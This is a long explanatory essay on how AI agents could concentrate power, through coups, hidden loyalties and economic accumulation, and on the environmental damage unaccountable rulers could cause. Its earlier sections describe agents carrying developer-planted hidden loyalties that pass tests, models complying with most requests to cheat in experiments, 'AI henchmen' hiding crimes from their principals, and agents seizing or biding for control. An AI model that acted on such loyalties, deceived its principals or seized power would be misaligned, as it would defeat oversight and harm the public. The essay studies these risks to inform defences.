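The people who build agents could also give them a hidden loyalty. An army might buy agents that pass all its tests, obey its generals for years, and then act for somebody at the company that made them. These agents would betray the army while staying faithful to the person who planted the loyalty. If they helped build the next generation of agents, they might pass the loyalty on.

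Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable agents. They could use the agents to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons before anybody else could, without needing to tamper with anything. If agents worked fifty times faster than people, like the company in Aguirre's example, a group with a three-month lead could do more than twelve years of human work before its rivals had comparable agents.

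All three routes require agents much better than today's at replacing soldiers and senior staff. A plotter whose agents are brilliant at computer work may still need people to guard a bridge. The argument explains how a coup could happen with little human support, but not how likely one is. Its central step, that agents would obey orders people refuse, is easier to check.

### Getting there slowly

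People can also gain command of most agents without seizing anything. Suppose one family owns a company that hosts AI agents, and the company is worth 1% of a country's wealth. It grows by 20% a year while everything else grows by 3%. It will be worth more than the rest of the country combined after *n* years, where

*n* = ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.03)

This comes to about 30 years. If the company grew by 50% a year, it would take about 12 years. Few companies grow that fast for that long, partly because they run out of customers, but a company whose agents could do almost any job would run out more slowly.

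Unlike the leaders of a coup, the family never has to give an order that a decent person might refuse. Its agents find customers, build data centres and buy land, and each purchase is legal. The family may also gain from having better agents than the people it bargains with, which is legal too. Principled human employees would probably have done the same work without complaint.

The two kinds of concentration therefore call for different defences. Stopping a coup depends on who can give orders to the army's agents on one night. A country can limit slow accumulation with taxes, competition law and wider ownership of shares. If pension funds owned the company instead of one family, the same growth would make millions of people richer, although whoever voted on the funds' behalf would then have a great deal of power.

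Slow accumulation at least gives people decades to respond, but responding gets harder every year as the family gets richer and can spend more on lawyers, newspapers and election campaigns. The family may also gain exclusive access to the best agents, and then it could attempt a coup.

### Asking people and machines to cheat

Nobody can ethically test whether agents would help overthrow a government, but researchers have tested whether agents will cheat for money. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments, most of which used a die. A participant watches ten rolls in private and reports the numbers, earning one US cent for each point reported. An honest participant earns 35 cents on average, while one who reports ten sixes earns 60.

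In one experiment by Köbis and colleagues, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine agent on how to report the rolls for them. The machine agent was GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Another 975 people acted as the human agents. They earned money for following their instructions, so refusing cost them money.

Human and machine agents nearly always obeyed requests to be honest. But when the instructions asked for full cheating, which meant reporting a six every time, GPT-4 complied with 93% of requests and the human agents with 42%. About half of the humans reported the rolls honestly instead. The gap remained when humans and machines received each other's instructions, so the wording doesn't explain it.

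Köbis and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a tax-reporting task. People earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, and had to declare their income, 35% of which would go to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, 26% of human agents complied, compared with 61% of machine agents.

| Request for full cheating | Human agents that complied | Machine agents that complied |
|---|---|---|
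| Reporting a six on every roll | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring no income | 26% | 61% |

Three newer models behaved much like GPT-4 in the die game. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Köbis and colleagues also tried adding various warnings. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, based on values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic profess. All the models except GPT-4 still mostly complied. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed right after the user's own instructions, but somebody would have to write a separate ban for every kind of wrongdoing.

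In the experiments, people also asked for more cheating when they didn't have to ask for it explicitly. When participants reported their own rolls, about 95% were honest. When they had to tell a machine which number to report for each roll, about 75% told it to report honestly. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% asked for honesty. A leader with faithful agents could likewise tell them to make sure the government survives the winter without mentioning the judges.

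These results support the claim that software carries out some orders that people refuse, but they don't show how widely that holds. The sums were tiny, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers may have trained later ones to refuse more. A model that misreports dice rolls might still refuse to help arrest a judge. People might also behave differently in a coup. They would have much stronger moral reasons to refuse, but a soldier who disobeys risks far more than the few cents at stake in these experiments.

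Machines also differ from people in how uniformly they respond to orders, which compliance rates don't capture. A hundred soldiers will disagree about an order, while a hundred copies of one model will mostly respond in the same way, so if one obeys, nearly all will. But if the developer has trained the model to refuse, the president loses his whole army at once. A country's safety could therefore depend heavily on what limits somebody has put on its agents' loyalty.

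### Agents that obey the law first

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to refuse illegal orders. They distinguish a *law-following AI*, which serves its principal within the law, from an *AI henchman*, which breaks the law whenever doing so would help its principal, all things considered.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare a good AI henchman to a careful drug smuggler, who keeps to the speed limit because being stopped would be worse for him than arriving late. The AI has no selfish reason to betray its principal for a shorter sentence, its owner may be able to erase its memory, and it doesn't act on impulse as many criminals do. It might even hide its crimes from its principal so that she could truthfully deny knowing about them.

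Ordinary people might also want henchmen, agents willing to break the law for them, because legal constraints limit what an agent can do for its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore expect healthy demand for henchmen if companies are allowed to sell them. They think the law should require agents to be law-following in high-stakes settings, above all in government. Courts could instead make principals pay for the harm their agents do, but this works poorly against a government because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits.

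The idea fits the common law of agency better than it may seem. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, cites O'Keefe and colleagues' point that agency law developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law. A human buyer can't excuse a theft by saying that the factory owner told him to steal. If software has no such duty, the principal has a kind of agent that the law wasn't designed for.

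In this scheme legislatures and courts set the limit, so control moves from users to the state. That would help against the president who lost the election, because his agents would stop obeying him when his term ended. It would help less against a president who controlled the legislature and changed the law first. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce this problem by emphasising core constitutional and criminal law, which a president usually can't change quickly. But if two courts disagreed about who won the election, the agents would still have to obey somebody, and some control would pass to whoever had trained them to interpret unclear law.

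Laws written for humans may also fail to cover what agents can do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a police officer who reads a few suspects' public posts poses little threat, but agents that read everybody's posts every day could give a ruler a list of likely opponents, perhaps without breaking any law. The paper adds that much of the law depends on intent, which is hard to apply to software.

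Someone also has to check that the agents will refuse. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider it essential to do this before a government gives agents any power. Ordinary tests might not be enough, since an agent with a hidden loyalty would presumably follow the law during them.

Even an agent that refuses an order provides only limited protection. If the president's agents decline to help, he can still look for other agents or people who will, as rulers have always done. It may still be reasonable for agents to do no more than refuse, because agents that removed leaders they judged to be lawbreakers would themselves hold a dangerous power.

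### Rules that companies write

Some developers also publish rules that forbid their models to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Such a rule can cover more than a ban on illegal acts, because it could stop an agent from helping a president who had changed the law to suit himself. Developers can also put it into effect without waiting for a legislature.

But the company then decides what counts as legitimate, so control moves from users to developers. In a disputed election, a private firm's view of who won could determine whether an army worked. A foreign government would have good reason to worry about buying agents on those terms. The people who run the company might also attempt a coup. They can rewrite their own rule, or publish it and secretly train the agents to make an exception for them.

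It therefore matters whether anyone outside the companies can check what they do. The main recent US attempt to arrange such checks is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

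Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of checks. The companies monitor their models during training and use, looking for threats in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and for models that hack into systems they weren't meant to enter. An internal team makes sure this monitoring works. Outside auditors assess it independently. An independent committee of each company's board reviews the audits and makes sure any problems are fixed.

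The accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing themselves.

On 3 December 2026 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December the companies are to set up the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still describes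 the accord as nonbinding.

The accord leaves nearly all control with the developers, since each company writes its own standards, chooses its own auditor and answers to its own board. It is also aimed at a different danger, that of a model acting on its own. Monitoring could catch a model that breaks into a power station, but neither law firm's summary mentions any limit on what a company's leaders, or the government, may tell a model to do. An auditor could usefully look for hidden loyalties, but the summaries don't list that among the auditor's tasks.

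Other parts of the government have more power to compel the companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has opened an investigation that Baker Botts expects will force executives to testify and hand over documents. The task force is considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies, and was due to report within 120 days of its creation in October. Stronger enforcement would shift some control from developers to an administration that also commands the military and may want agents for military use.

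### Spreading the agents around

Another way to limit a few people's power is to give others capable agents too. If parliament, the courts, the opposition and the press can all use agents as good as the president's, they have a better chance of noticing and resisting a plot. An army can also buy agents from several suppliers, so that no single company can make all the army's agents disloyal at once.

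Buying agents from several suppliers can make a coup less likely or more likely, depending on how many agents the coup would need. Suppose an army buys all its agents from one company, and there is a 5% chance that someone there has given them a hidden loyalty. If the army instead buys a third of its agents from each of three companies, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance that all the agents have hidden loyalties is 0.05<sup>3</sup>, or one in 8,000. But the chance that at least a third of them do is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14%. So the army is far safer if a coup requires nearly all its agents, but in more danger if a third would be enough. These figures don't hold if people at different companies plot together.

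The state sets this limit through what it buys, or developers set it through whom they sell to. Unlike the other limits, it moves control towards users, which is also its main drawback because some users will want to do harm. O'Keefe and colleagues mention terrorists who might use agents to design new weapons. A developer can reduce that danger by restricting its best agents to a few trusted customers, but exclusive access is one of the routes to a coup.

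### The case for concentration

Some people think a degree of concentration would be safer. Competition can force people to hand over decisions they would rather keep, and it leaves developers little time to check their work. A single project with no rivals could take as long as it needed.

In the earlier race between two teams, Team B spent a month on checking that worked half the time, which left it with a one-in-six chance of winning with a trustworthy AI. If the two teams merged, nobody could overtake them, so they would have an even chance of a trustworthy AI after one month of checking. If each further month gave them the same chance, that would rise to 75% after two months. The merged team could also decide not to build anything until it was satisfied.

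This is a strong argument if untrustworthy AI is the greatest danger, but it assumes that the merged team would use the time well. Its leaders might be overconfident, with no rival team to point out their mistakes. The leaders would also have exclusive access to the best agents in the world. The merger is meant to end a race, but it could start a worse one if other countries rushed to catch up or attacked before the project finished.

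The argument also shows only that stopping a race requires a single project, not that the project needs a single commander. The merged team could, for instance, require its agents to accept a major order only if five of seven independent bodies approved it, including courts and governments that distrust one another. This would slow decisions, but delay matters less when no rival is trying to catch up. The difficulty is getting the project's leaders to agree to such a rule before their agents are so capable that the leaders no longer need anyone else's agreement.

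### A few people or the machines

People who worry about AI also disagree about which would be worse, a few humans ruling the world or AI ruling it for its own ends. Someone who thinks AI rule would be far worse may accept some risk of dictatorship to prevent it, for example by supporting a single AI project.

One reason to prefer human rulers to AI rulers is that they share needs and pleasures with the people they rule. A dictator needs the same air, may love his children, and usually wants some people around to admire him. An AI with strange aims might have no use for people at all. A dictator can also change his mind, and every dictator so far has eventually died.

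On the other hand, a person who seizes a country is likely to be more ruthless than most, and people can be vengeful and cruel in ways that an indifferent machine would not be. A dictator with faithful agents would also not be restrained by the need for willing helpers, and he could instruct the agents to enforce his wishes after his death. An AI that ended up in charge might have absorbed fairly decent values from its training, even if nobody had meant it to rule.

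No evidence settles whether a human or an AI ruler would be better, and the answer must depend on which person and which AI. People would be better off under a kind autocrat than under an AI that took the farmland for other uses, but they would be better off under an AI that cared about them than under a sadist. Either ruler would dominate everyone else in Pettit's sense.

A coup staged with AI agents may also help the agents themselves take over. Whoever stages it has to give the agents enough power to overcome a state, and can't let many people check them, since those people might expose the plot. If the agents have aims of their own, this makes it much easier for them to seize control. Measures that prevent coups may therefore also make an AI takeover less likely.

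If the coup succeeded and the agents kept obeying its leader, that would be some evidence that they were loyal, because they could have kept the country for themselves. It would not be conclusive, since agents that wanted more than one country might hand over the first and wait for a chance to take more.

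## Why a few people in command might damage the environment

Suppose the coup succeeds and the agents stay loyal to the president. A few months later, one of them reports that he could make a billion euros from a gold mine that would poison the country's main river. People downstream would lose far more than a billion, but they can't vote him out, and no official has to sign a permit. The argument that concentrated control would lead to many decisions like this one has four premises:

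1. The people in command can act without anyone else's consent.
2. They bear little of the damage themselves.
3. They gain from the activity that causes it.
4. Nothing else restrains them.

Economists have studied how people behave when others bear the damage, and there have been rulers who ignored every objection. But the idea that AI agents would put more people in the president's position is mostly inference.

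### When damage pays

Call the president's gain from the mine *G*, the total damage to everyone *D*, and the share of the damage that falls on him *s*. If he cares only about his own gains and losses, he will open the mine when

*G* > *sD*

Suppose *G* is €1 billion, *D* is €100 billion and *s* is 0.5%. The poisoned river costs him €0.5 billion, so he still gains €0.5 billion overall, while everyone else loses €99.5 billion. He would leave the gold in the ground only if he bore more than 1% of the damage, or if the total damage exceeded €200 billion.

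The economist Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, applied the same arithmetic to lobbies. A typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning power, so it has no reason to stop seeking favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what its members gain. A group can therefore bear little of the harm it causes even without a dictator's powers.

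The president needs to be able to build the mine without the consent of the people downstream. If they could refuse, he would have to offer them €99.5 billion to let him make €1 billion, so he wouldn't build it. Olson points out that an autocrat, by definition, can overrule any judge. But he can't simply overrule a foreign government, and if the river crosses a border, the neighbouring countries may have armies and agents of their own.

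Olson notes that even very rich rulers want more than they can personally consume. In his view, most of the harm autocrats do to society comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, which has no obvious limit.

The premise that nothing else restrains him is the hardest to satisfy, because it rules out even a weak conscience. If he gives other people's losses a weight *a* compared with his own, he opens the mine only when

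*G* > *sD* + *a*(1 − *s*)*D*

With *a* at just 1%, other people's losses count for almost €1 billion in his calculation, and he leaves the gold alone. If the mine did only €3 billion of damage, he would have to care about others a third as much as he cares about himself before he gave it up. Someone who has just seized a country may not have even a little concern for others, and a little would prevent only the most wasteful damage. It would not stop the many projects that cost the world two or three times what they earn.

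### A ruler who owns nearly everything

The main objection to this argument is that a ruler may bear a large share of the damage he causes. If the president bore half of the damage instead of 0.5%, the mine would cost him €50 billion and he wouldn't consider it. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) starts with a bandit who takes over a territory. Once he has a monopoly on crime there, he has an "encompassing" stake in what the territory produces, so he limits his own theft and pays for things that benefit everyone.

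Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed, who took what they could and left. A ruler who collects a third of any increase in national income will pay for a public good as long as each extra euro he spends raises that income by at least €3. By the same reasoning, he would spend €10 billion to clean up a river if this saved the country more than €30 billion.

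This restraint depends on how far ahead he looks. Suppose the president bears half of the €100 billion in damage, but the damage is spread evenly over a century and he cares only about the next year. His share of that year's damage is €0.5 billion, the same as when he bore 0.5% of the total, so he opens the mine. Olson argues that a ruler with no interest in the future behaves like a roving bandit. Such a ruler would fell a forest whenever the timber was worth more than one year's income from the living trees.

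If faithful agents made the president almost impossible to overthrow, he could expect to rule for decades and would have more reason to look after the river. But if they also did his subjects' work, he would no longer need their taxes, and he would lose little if a village were poisoned. Olson did not discuss machines, so both effects are inferences from his theory.

The ruler also has a stake only in what he values. He will protect fisheries that pay him, but perhaps not a frog species that has never made money.

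### One owner or two hundred

Now suppose 200 people each own 0.5% of the world, and each can open a mine that earns its owner €1 billion and does €100 billion of damage. Each reasons as the president did and opens the mine. Together the mines do €20 trillion of damage, so each owner gains €1 billion, bears €100 billion and ends up €99 billion worse off. If one person owned everything, she would open none of the mines.

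Environmental damage can occur without a dictator when the resource is a commons, which many people use and nobody controls. Climate change is the largest example, since each country gets the benefits of burning its own fuel but bears only part of the harm.

When people do damage knowingly, how well they are shielded from the harm matters more than how few of them are in command. One commander who bears most of the harm usually has good reason to prevent it, while many users who each bear a little may ruin a shared resource. Concentrated command is dangerous when someone commands far more than she has at stake, like the head of a company whose agents run mines on five continents, none near her home.

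### The free driver

A principal can also harm others while bearing the full effects of her decision at home. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, discusses cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Mount Pinatubo's eruption did this in 1991 and lowered the average surface temperature by about half a degree for a year or two. Weitzman cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year to offset this century's projected warming, so a determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone if nobody stopped it.

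Cutting emissions is expensive, so countries are tempted to *free-ride* and let others pay, and the world cuts too little. Cooling the planet with particles is so cheap that countries are tempted to do too much of it. The country that wants the most cooling can supply it, and every other country gets the same amount, whether it wants it or not. Weitzman calls the country that supplies the cooling the *free driver*.

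For example, suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1°C of cooling. The world gets 1°C. Weitzman thinks too much cooling is riskier than too little, and somewhat arbitrarily proposes to count each degree of excess three times as heavily as each degree of shortfall. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the five countries' losses add up to

3/4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 2.55

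With no cooling at all, they would be

1/4 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 1) = 0.4

The free driver has left the group more than six times worse off than if nobody had acted. This result depends on how much the countries disagree. If they wanted 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1°C of cooling, their losses would be 0.75 with the free driver and 1 with no cooling, so the free driver would leave them better off.

Weitzman's remedy is to require three-quarters of the world's votes for any increase in cooling and only a quarter for any decrease. In the first example, four of the five countries would vote to go from 0 to 0.1°C, but only three would vote to go to 0.2°C. Cooling would stop at 0.1°C, where total losses are 0.375, the lowest possible. Weitzman admits that the proposal is almost surely naive, since countries rarely agree to be bound by international votes.

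Giving more parties powerful agents would make this problem worse. Suppose each party that can afford to cool the planet is equally likely to want any amount between 0 and 1°C. If only one party can afford it, it will choose 0.5°C on average. If nine can, the highest of their nine preferred amounts will average 0.9°C. Cheap and capable agents might let many more parties try, including companies and rich individuals. The agents might also make it easier to undo someone else's cooling, which Weitzman assumes is difficult. The parties could then end up fighting over the temperature, and he thinks the outcome would be anarchy.

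### The Aral Sea, the sparrows and the marshes

In 1960 the Aral Sea, in Soviet Central Asia, was the world's fourth-largest lake. By 1987 its level had fallen by nearly 13 metres and it had lost 40% of its area and 66% of its water, according to Micklin's *Desiccation of the Aral Sea*. Some dry years contributed, but the main cause was irrigation, mostly from the two rivers that fed the lake. The irrigated area in its basin grew from about 5 million hectares in 1960 to 7.6 million in 1987.

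Soviet planners expected the Aral Sea to shrink. Many experts thought river water was worth far more on fields than in the lake, and some thought it desirable for the lake to shrink to a pool of brine. They largely dismissed the idea that salt would blow off the dry lakebed and damage farms, and nobody heeded the few scientists who disagreed. By the 1980s, storms were carrying an estimated 43 million tonnes of salt a year onto the surrounding land. The annual fish catch had fallen from 48,000 tonnes to nothing, ending a fishery that had reportedly supported 60,000 jobs. Planners had kept expanding the irrigated area even though the losses were quite evident by the mid-1960s, according to *Asia's Environments* (2021). In 2014, the lake had 10% of its 1960 area and 4% of its volume, according to *The Aral Sea*.

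The case fits poorly with the theory of encompassing interest, because the Soviet state controlled the fish canneries as well as the cotton fields. It bore the loss of the fishery and considered the cotton worth it. Its planners had underestimated the rest of the damage, much of which fell on people in the river deltas who had little say in the decision.

Mao Zedong's campaign against sparrows was more clearly a mistake. In 1958 China set out to exterminate "four pests", including sparrows because they ate grain. But sparrows also feed insects to their young, and the biologist Zhu Xi had warned that Prussia once killed its sparrows, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds. Mao went ahead anyway, and over two years people killed about two billion sparrows by smashing nests, firing slingshots and banging pots until the birds dropped from exhaustion. When some sparrows took refuge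 at the Polish embassy in Beijing and the Poles refused to let anyone in, a crowd surrounded the building and drummed for two days, after which the staff cleared away the dead birds with shovels.

Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimated how killing the sparrows affected harvests. They compared counties with more and less suitable habitat for sparrows. Harvests were similar before the campaign, but afterwards rice and wheat yields fell further in the counties with better habitat. The researchers estimate that killing the sparrows caused about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields during the famine of 1959–61 and nearly two million deaths. The whole famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people. The government made matters worse by demanding more grain from the counties that had lost the most sparrows, apparently because it expected their harvests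 to improve.

Nobody counted the sparrows county by county, so these figures rely on a model of where sparrows could live. Frank and colleagues checked the model against data on bird numbers and controlled for several other policies of the time.

Mao gained nothing from the insects, so *G* > *sD* doesn't explain what he did. He was wrong about *D*, and he had the power to impose his error on the whole country. If each province had decided for itself, some would probably have kept their sparrows, and the others could have seen the difference within a year. So for mistakes, concentration matters more than insulation. A summary of the study on the economics site VoxDev compares the campaign to solar geoengineering, where a plan that looks reasonable could also have disastrous side effects.

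Saddam Hussein's government deliberately drained the Mesopotamian marshes. After an uprising in southern Iraq in 1991, it diverted the water that fed the marshes, which sheltered rebels and were home to the Marsh Arabs. Most of the marshland dried out and most of its people left. A ruler who wants the damage has no reason to stop as it grows, unless it starts to reach his supporters.

### Whether democracies do better

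If rulers who answer to nobody are bad for the environment, democracies should do better. Olson's theory also suggests this, because an autocrat loses only tax revenue when the country gets poorer, while a majority of voters also loses wages and profits and so bears more of the harm.

*Exploring the democracy-climate nexus* (Lindvall and Karlsson, 2024) reviewed 72 articles and book chapters and found that democracies tend to adopt better climate policies, but found only weak evidence that they emit less carbon dioxide. None of the studies suggests that autocracies do better, according to a summary on the Uppsala University blog Climate Change Leadership.

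One reason for caution about democracies' lower emissions is that democracies export some of their pollution. Bernauer, Böhmelt and Henninger (2025) argue in *Shifting environmental pollution abroad contributes to lower emissions in democracies* that this explains part of their better record. Voters who buy steel from a foreign furnace don't breathe its smoke, so they are insulated from the harm much like the president with his mine.

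Countries that become less democratic don't clearly do more environmental damage either. Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025), in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, looked at 160 countries between 1991 and 2022. They counted a country as backsliding if it fell by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale of electoral democracy. They found no significant effect on the number of climate policies a country adopted or on its emissions per person. The result held for right-wing governments and for larger falls in democracy. However, their count didn't capture repeals of climate policies, which one might expect a new strongman to try first. Emissions also change slowly, because power stations last for decades whoever is in office.

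The pattern is clearer for forests. *New evidence reveals curvilinear relationship between levels of democracy and deforestation* (Böhmelt and Bernauer, 2025) found that partial democracies lose forest fastest, the most democratic countries have the best record, and full autocracies come in between. Böhmelt and Bernauer suggest that leaders who face contested elections but weak courts hand out logging rights to groups whose support they need. They cite a 2023 study by Sanford, in which countries moving towards democracy lost an extra 0.8% of their forest a year, and slightly more in election years. An insecure leader who gives up forest to survive the next election behaves much like Olson's ruler who cares only about next year.

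The kind of restraint on a leader may also matter. *The diverse impacts of democracy on greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) reports that participation in civil society reduces emissions more than judges who can constrain the government do. If so, independent courts would not fully make up for people no longer taking part.

This evidence gives some support to the view that unaccountable rulers protect the environment less well, but the differences are much smaller than you would expect from the argument about a few all-powerful commanders. All of it comes from governments that needed millions of people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, so it doesn't cover a ruler who could rely on faithful AI agents instead.

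### What faithful agents would add

The most direct effect of agents is to lower costs. Suppose the gold is worth €1.2 billion and a human workforce would charge €1 billion to dig it up. The president would gain €0.2 billion, less than the €0.5 billion that poisoning the river would cost him, so he doesn't dig. If agents can run the mine for €0.2 billion, his gain rises to €1 billion, which is more than he would lose from the poisoned river, so he digs.

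Agents could also reduce the power someone needs to do this kind of harm. Mao had to mobilise millions of people against the sparrows, which only the leader of a vast state could have done. With enough machines, a much less powerful person might manage it. Having no staff who might refuse orders matters a lot in a coup but might matter less here, because millions of Chinese people joined Mao's campaign, and draining a lake or clearing a forest feels like ordinary work to most of those who do it.

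Speed is a bigger worry. The sparrow campaign began in 1958, insects were swarming by 1959, and in 1960 Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. By then most of the sparrows were dead, and China reportedly had to import 250,000 from the Soviet Union. Agents that could finish such a campaign in a month would be done before anyone had time to notice the insects.

But faithful agents would also give warnings. Mao wanted bigger harvests, so an agent serving him would have told him that sparrows feed insects to their young, and might have proposed a trial in a few counties first. He ignored a similar warning from Zhu Xi but changed his mind within months of a scientific report in late 1959. He might have listened sooner to an adviser whose loyalty he didn't doubt. The Soviet planners might have reconsidered if they had known about the salt storms. A warning would not have saved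 the marshes, because Saddam Hussein's government already knew what would happen and wanted it.

Warnings also wouldn't stop the president with the mine, since he already knows the figures. His agents might still find a cleaner way to extract the gold, and he would choose it if it cost him less than the €0.5 billion he would lose from the poisoned river. If it cost more, he would tell them to use the dirty method. Agents that put the law first would refuse if the mine was illegal, but a president can usually change mining rules more easily than a constitution.

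Faithful agents could even remove his reasons for restraint. Suppose he bears 2% of the damage because his own farms lie along the river. The mine would cost him €2 billion, so he would turn it down. If he asked his agents how to make it worthwhile, they might suggest spending €0.3 billion on moving his farms and filtering his water, which would cut his share of the damage to 0.2%, or €0.2 billion. He would then make €0.5 billion from the mine, and everyone else would lose almost €100 billion. The agents would have served him faithfully by shielding him from the pollution without preventing it. They could do this only while he had somewhere cleaner to move to.

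## How severe the damage to the biosphere could be

The president can move his farms if one river is poisoned, but he couldn't escape damage to the whole planet. AI agents might help people do damage on that scale in three ways. Industry could grow so large that its side effects ruin the living world, even though nobody wants that. The people in command could neglect things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and breathable air. Or someone could damage the living world on purpose, or threaten to.

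### The heat limit

Cleaner technology could reduce most side effects of a bigger industry, such as smoke and carbon emissions. Waste heat is harder to avoid. Machines eventually turn nearly all the energy they use into heat. The Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. The Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko warned about this in 1969.

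Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts, of power. Spread over the Earth's whole surface, that is 0.04 watts per square metre, which hardly matters at the moment. According to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), human changes to the greenhouse effect add 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

Now suppose people used a hundred times as much energy and got none of it from the sun. Waste heat would rise to 4 watts per square metre, close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, this would take

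ln 100 / ln 1.023 ≈ 200 years

If energy use doubled every year, it would take less than seven.

Balbi and Lingam give a simple formula for the warming. The Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, and it absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. With *Q* watts of waste heat per square metre, it would warm by

Δ*T* = 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1]

For *Q* = 4, the warming is 1.2°C, on top of any from greenhouse gases. The true figure would probably be higher, because the formula leaves out how warming would change the atmosphere. When Balbi and Lingam applied it to the heat that industrial regions might produce in 2100, it gave 0.36°C, while climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54°C.

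They also discuss levels of warming that could be disastrous. One modelling study found that a rapid rise of about 6°C might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. A rise of 12°C could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals, and at about 42°C the Earth could start to lose its oceans. The formula shows how much energy each would take:

| Energy use compared with today | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming | Time at 2.3% growth | Time if use doubles yearly |
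|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 | 1.2°C | 200 years | 7 years |
| 500 times | 20 | 6°C | 270 years | 9 years |
| 1,050 times | 42 | 12°C | 310 years | 10 years |
| 4,300 times | 172 | 42°C | 370 years | 12 years |

These are the temperatures at which the Earth would eventually settle. The oceans warm slowly, so if energy use doubled every year, people could build enough machines to cause 6°C of warming before they felt much of it.

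The table is not a forecast. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* extends the same kind of growth for 400 years and finds that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water. The formula gives a similar result, 94°C, but people would presumably intervene before then.

### Why solar power is different

A solar panel uses sunlight that would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway. It adds heat only if it reflects less light than the ground it covers.

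For example, suppose a bright desert reflects 30% of sunlight and a solar panel reflects 10%. Out of every 100 units of sunlight, the panel absorbs 90 where the sand would have absorbed 70, so the Earth gains 20 units of heat. If the panel turns a fifth of what it absorbs into electricity, it produces 18 units. Solar power in the desert therefore adds about as much heat as the electricity it supplies. On darker ground that also reflects 10%, it adds none. A nuclear power station supplying the same electricity would add 18 units of heat, plus the waste heat from generating it.

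A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts by the researcher Damon Binder, estimates that solar panels covering all the land on Earth could supply about 6,000 TW. A hundredfold rise in energy use, to 2,000 TW, would require covering a third of that land. Solar power could keep the planet cool and still do enormous damage, because the panels would replace forests and farms.

### What AI uses now

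Data centres used roughly 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, much of it for purposes other than AI. That is about 0.3% of the 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy humanity uses in a year, or somewhat more if the fuel burned to generate the electricity is included. Spread over the Earth, the heat from this electricity comes to about 0.0001 watts per square metre, 25,000 times less than the greenhouse effect people have added. Even if data centres doubled their energy use every year, their heat alone would take about 15 years to reach 4 watts per square metre.

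Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, claim that heat will be the main bottleneck on AI in the coming decades if computation keeps growing exponentially. They draw curves of energy use approaching a limit beyond which ecosystems collapse, but the curves are only illustrations, and they give no value for the limit. They also write that the Earth's heat outlet is "already performing near maximum capacity", but it has no such maximum. Under the physical law they cite, a warmer planet radiates more heat, about 3.3 more watts per square metre for each degree of warming.

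They also claim, more hopefully, that AI could save more energy than it uses, for instance by finding better routes for cargo ships. This is plausible for ships, but they don't show that it holds for the whole economy, and they accept that people might use the saved energy for more growth. Their paper is right that fossil and nuclear energy add heat in a way that solar energy mostly doesn't. But it gives little reason to worry about heat from data centres in the near future, unless AI also makes the rest of industry grow much faster.

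### Robots that build robots

World energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, explain how it might come to double every year. At first, AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. Then robots would replace the workers and build more robots and factories, which would build still more. Eventually, microscopic machines might do the building.

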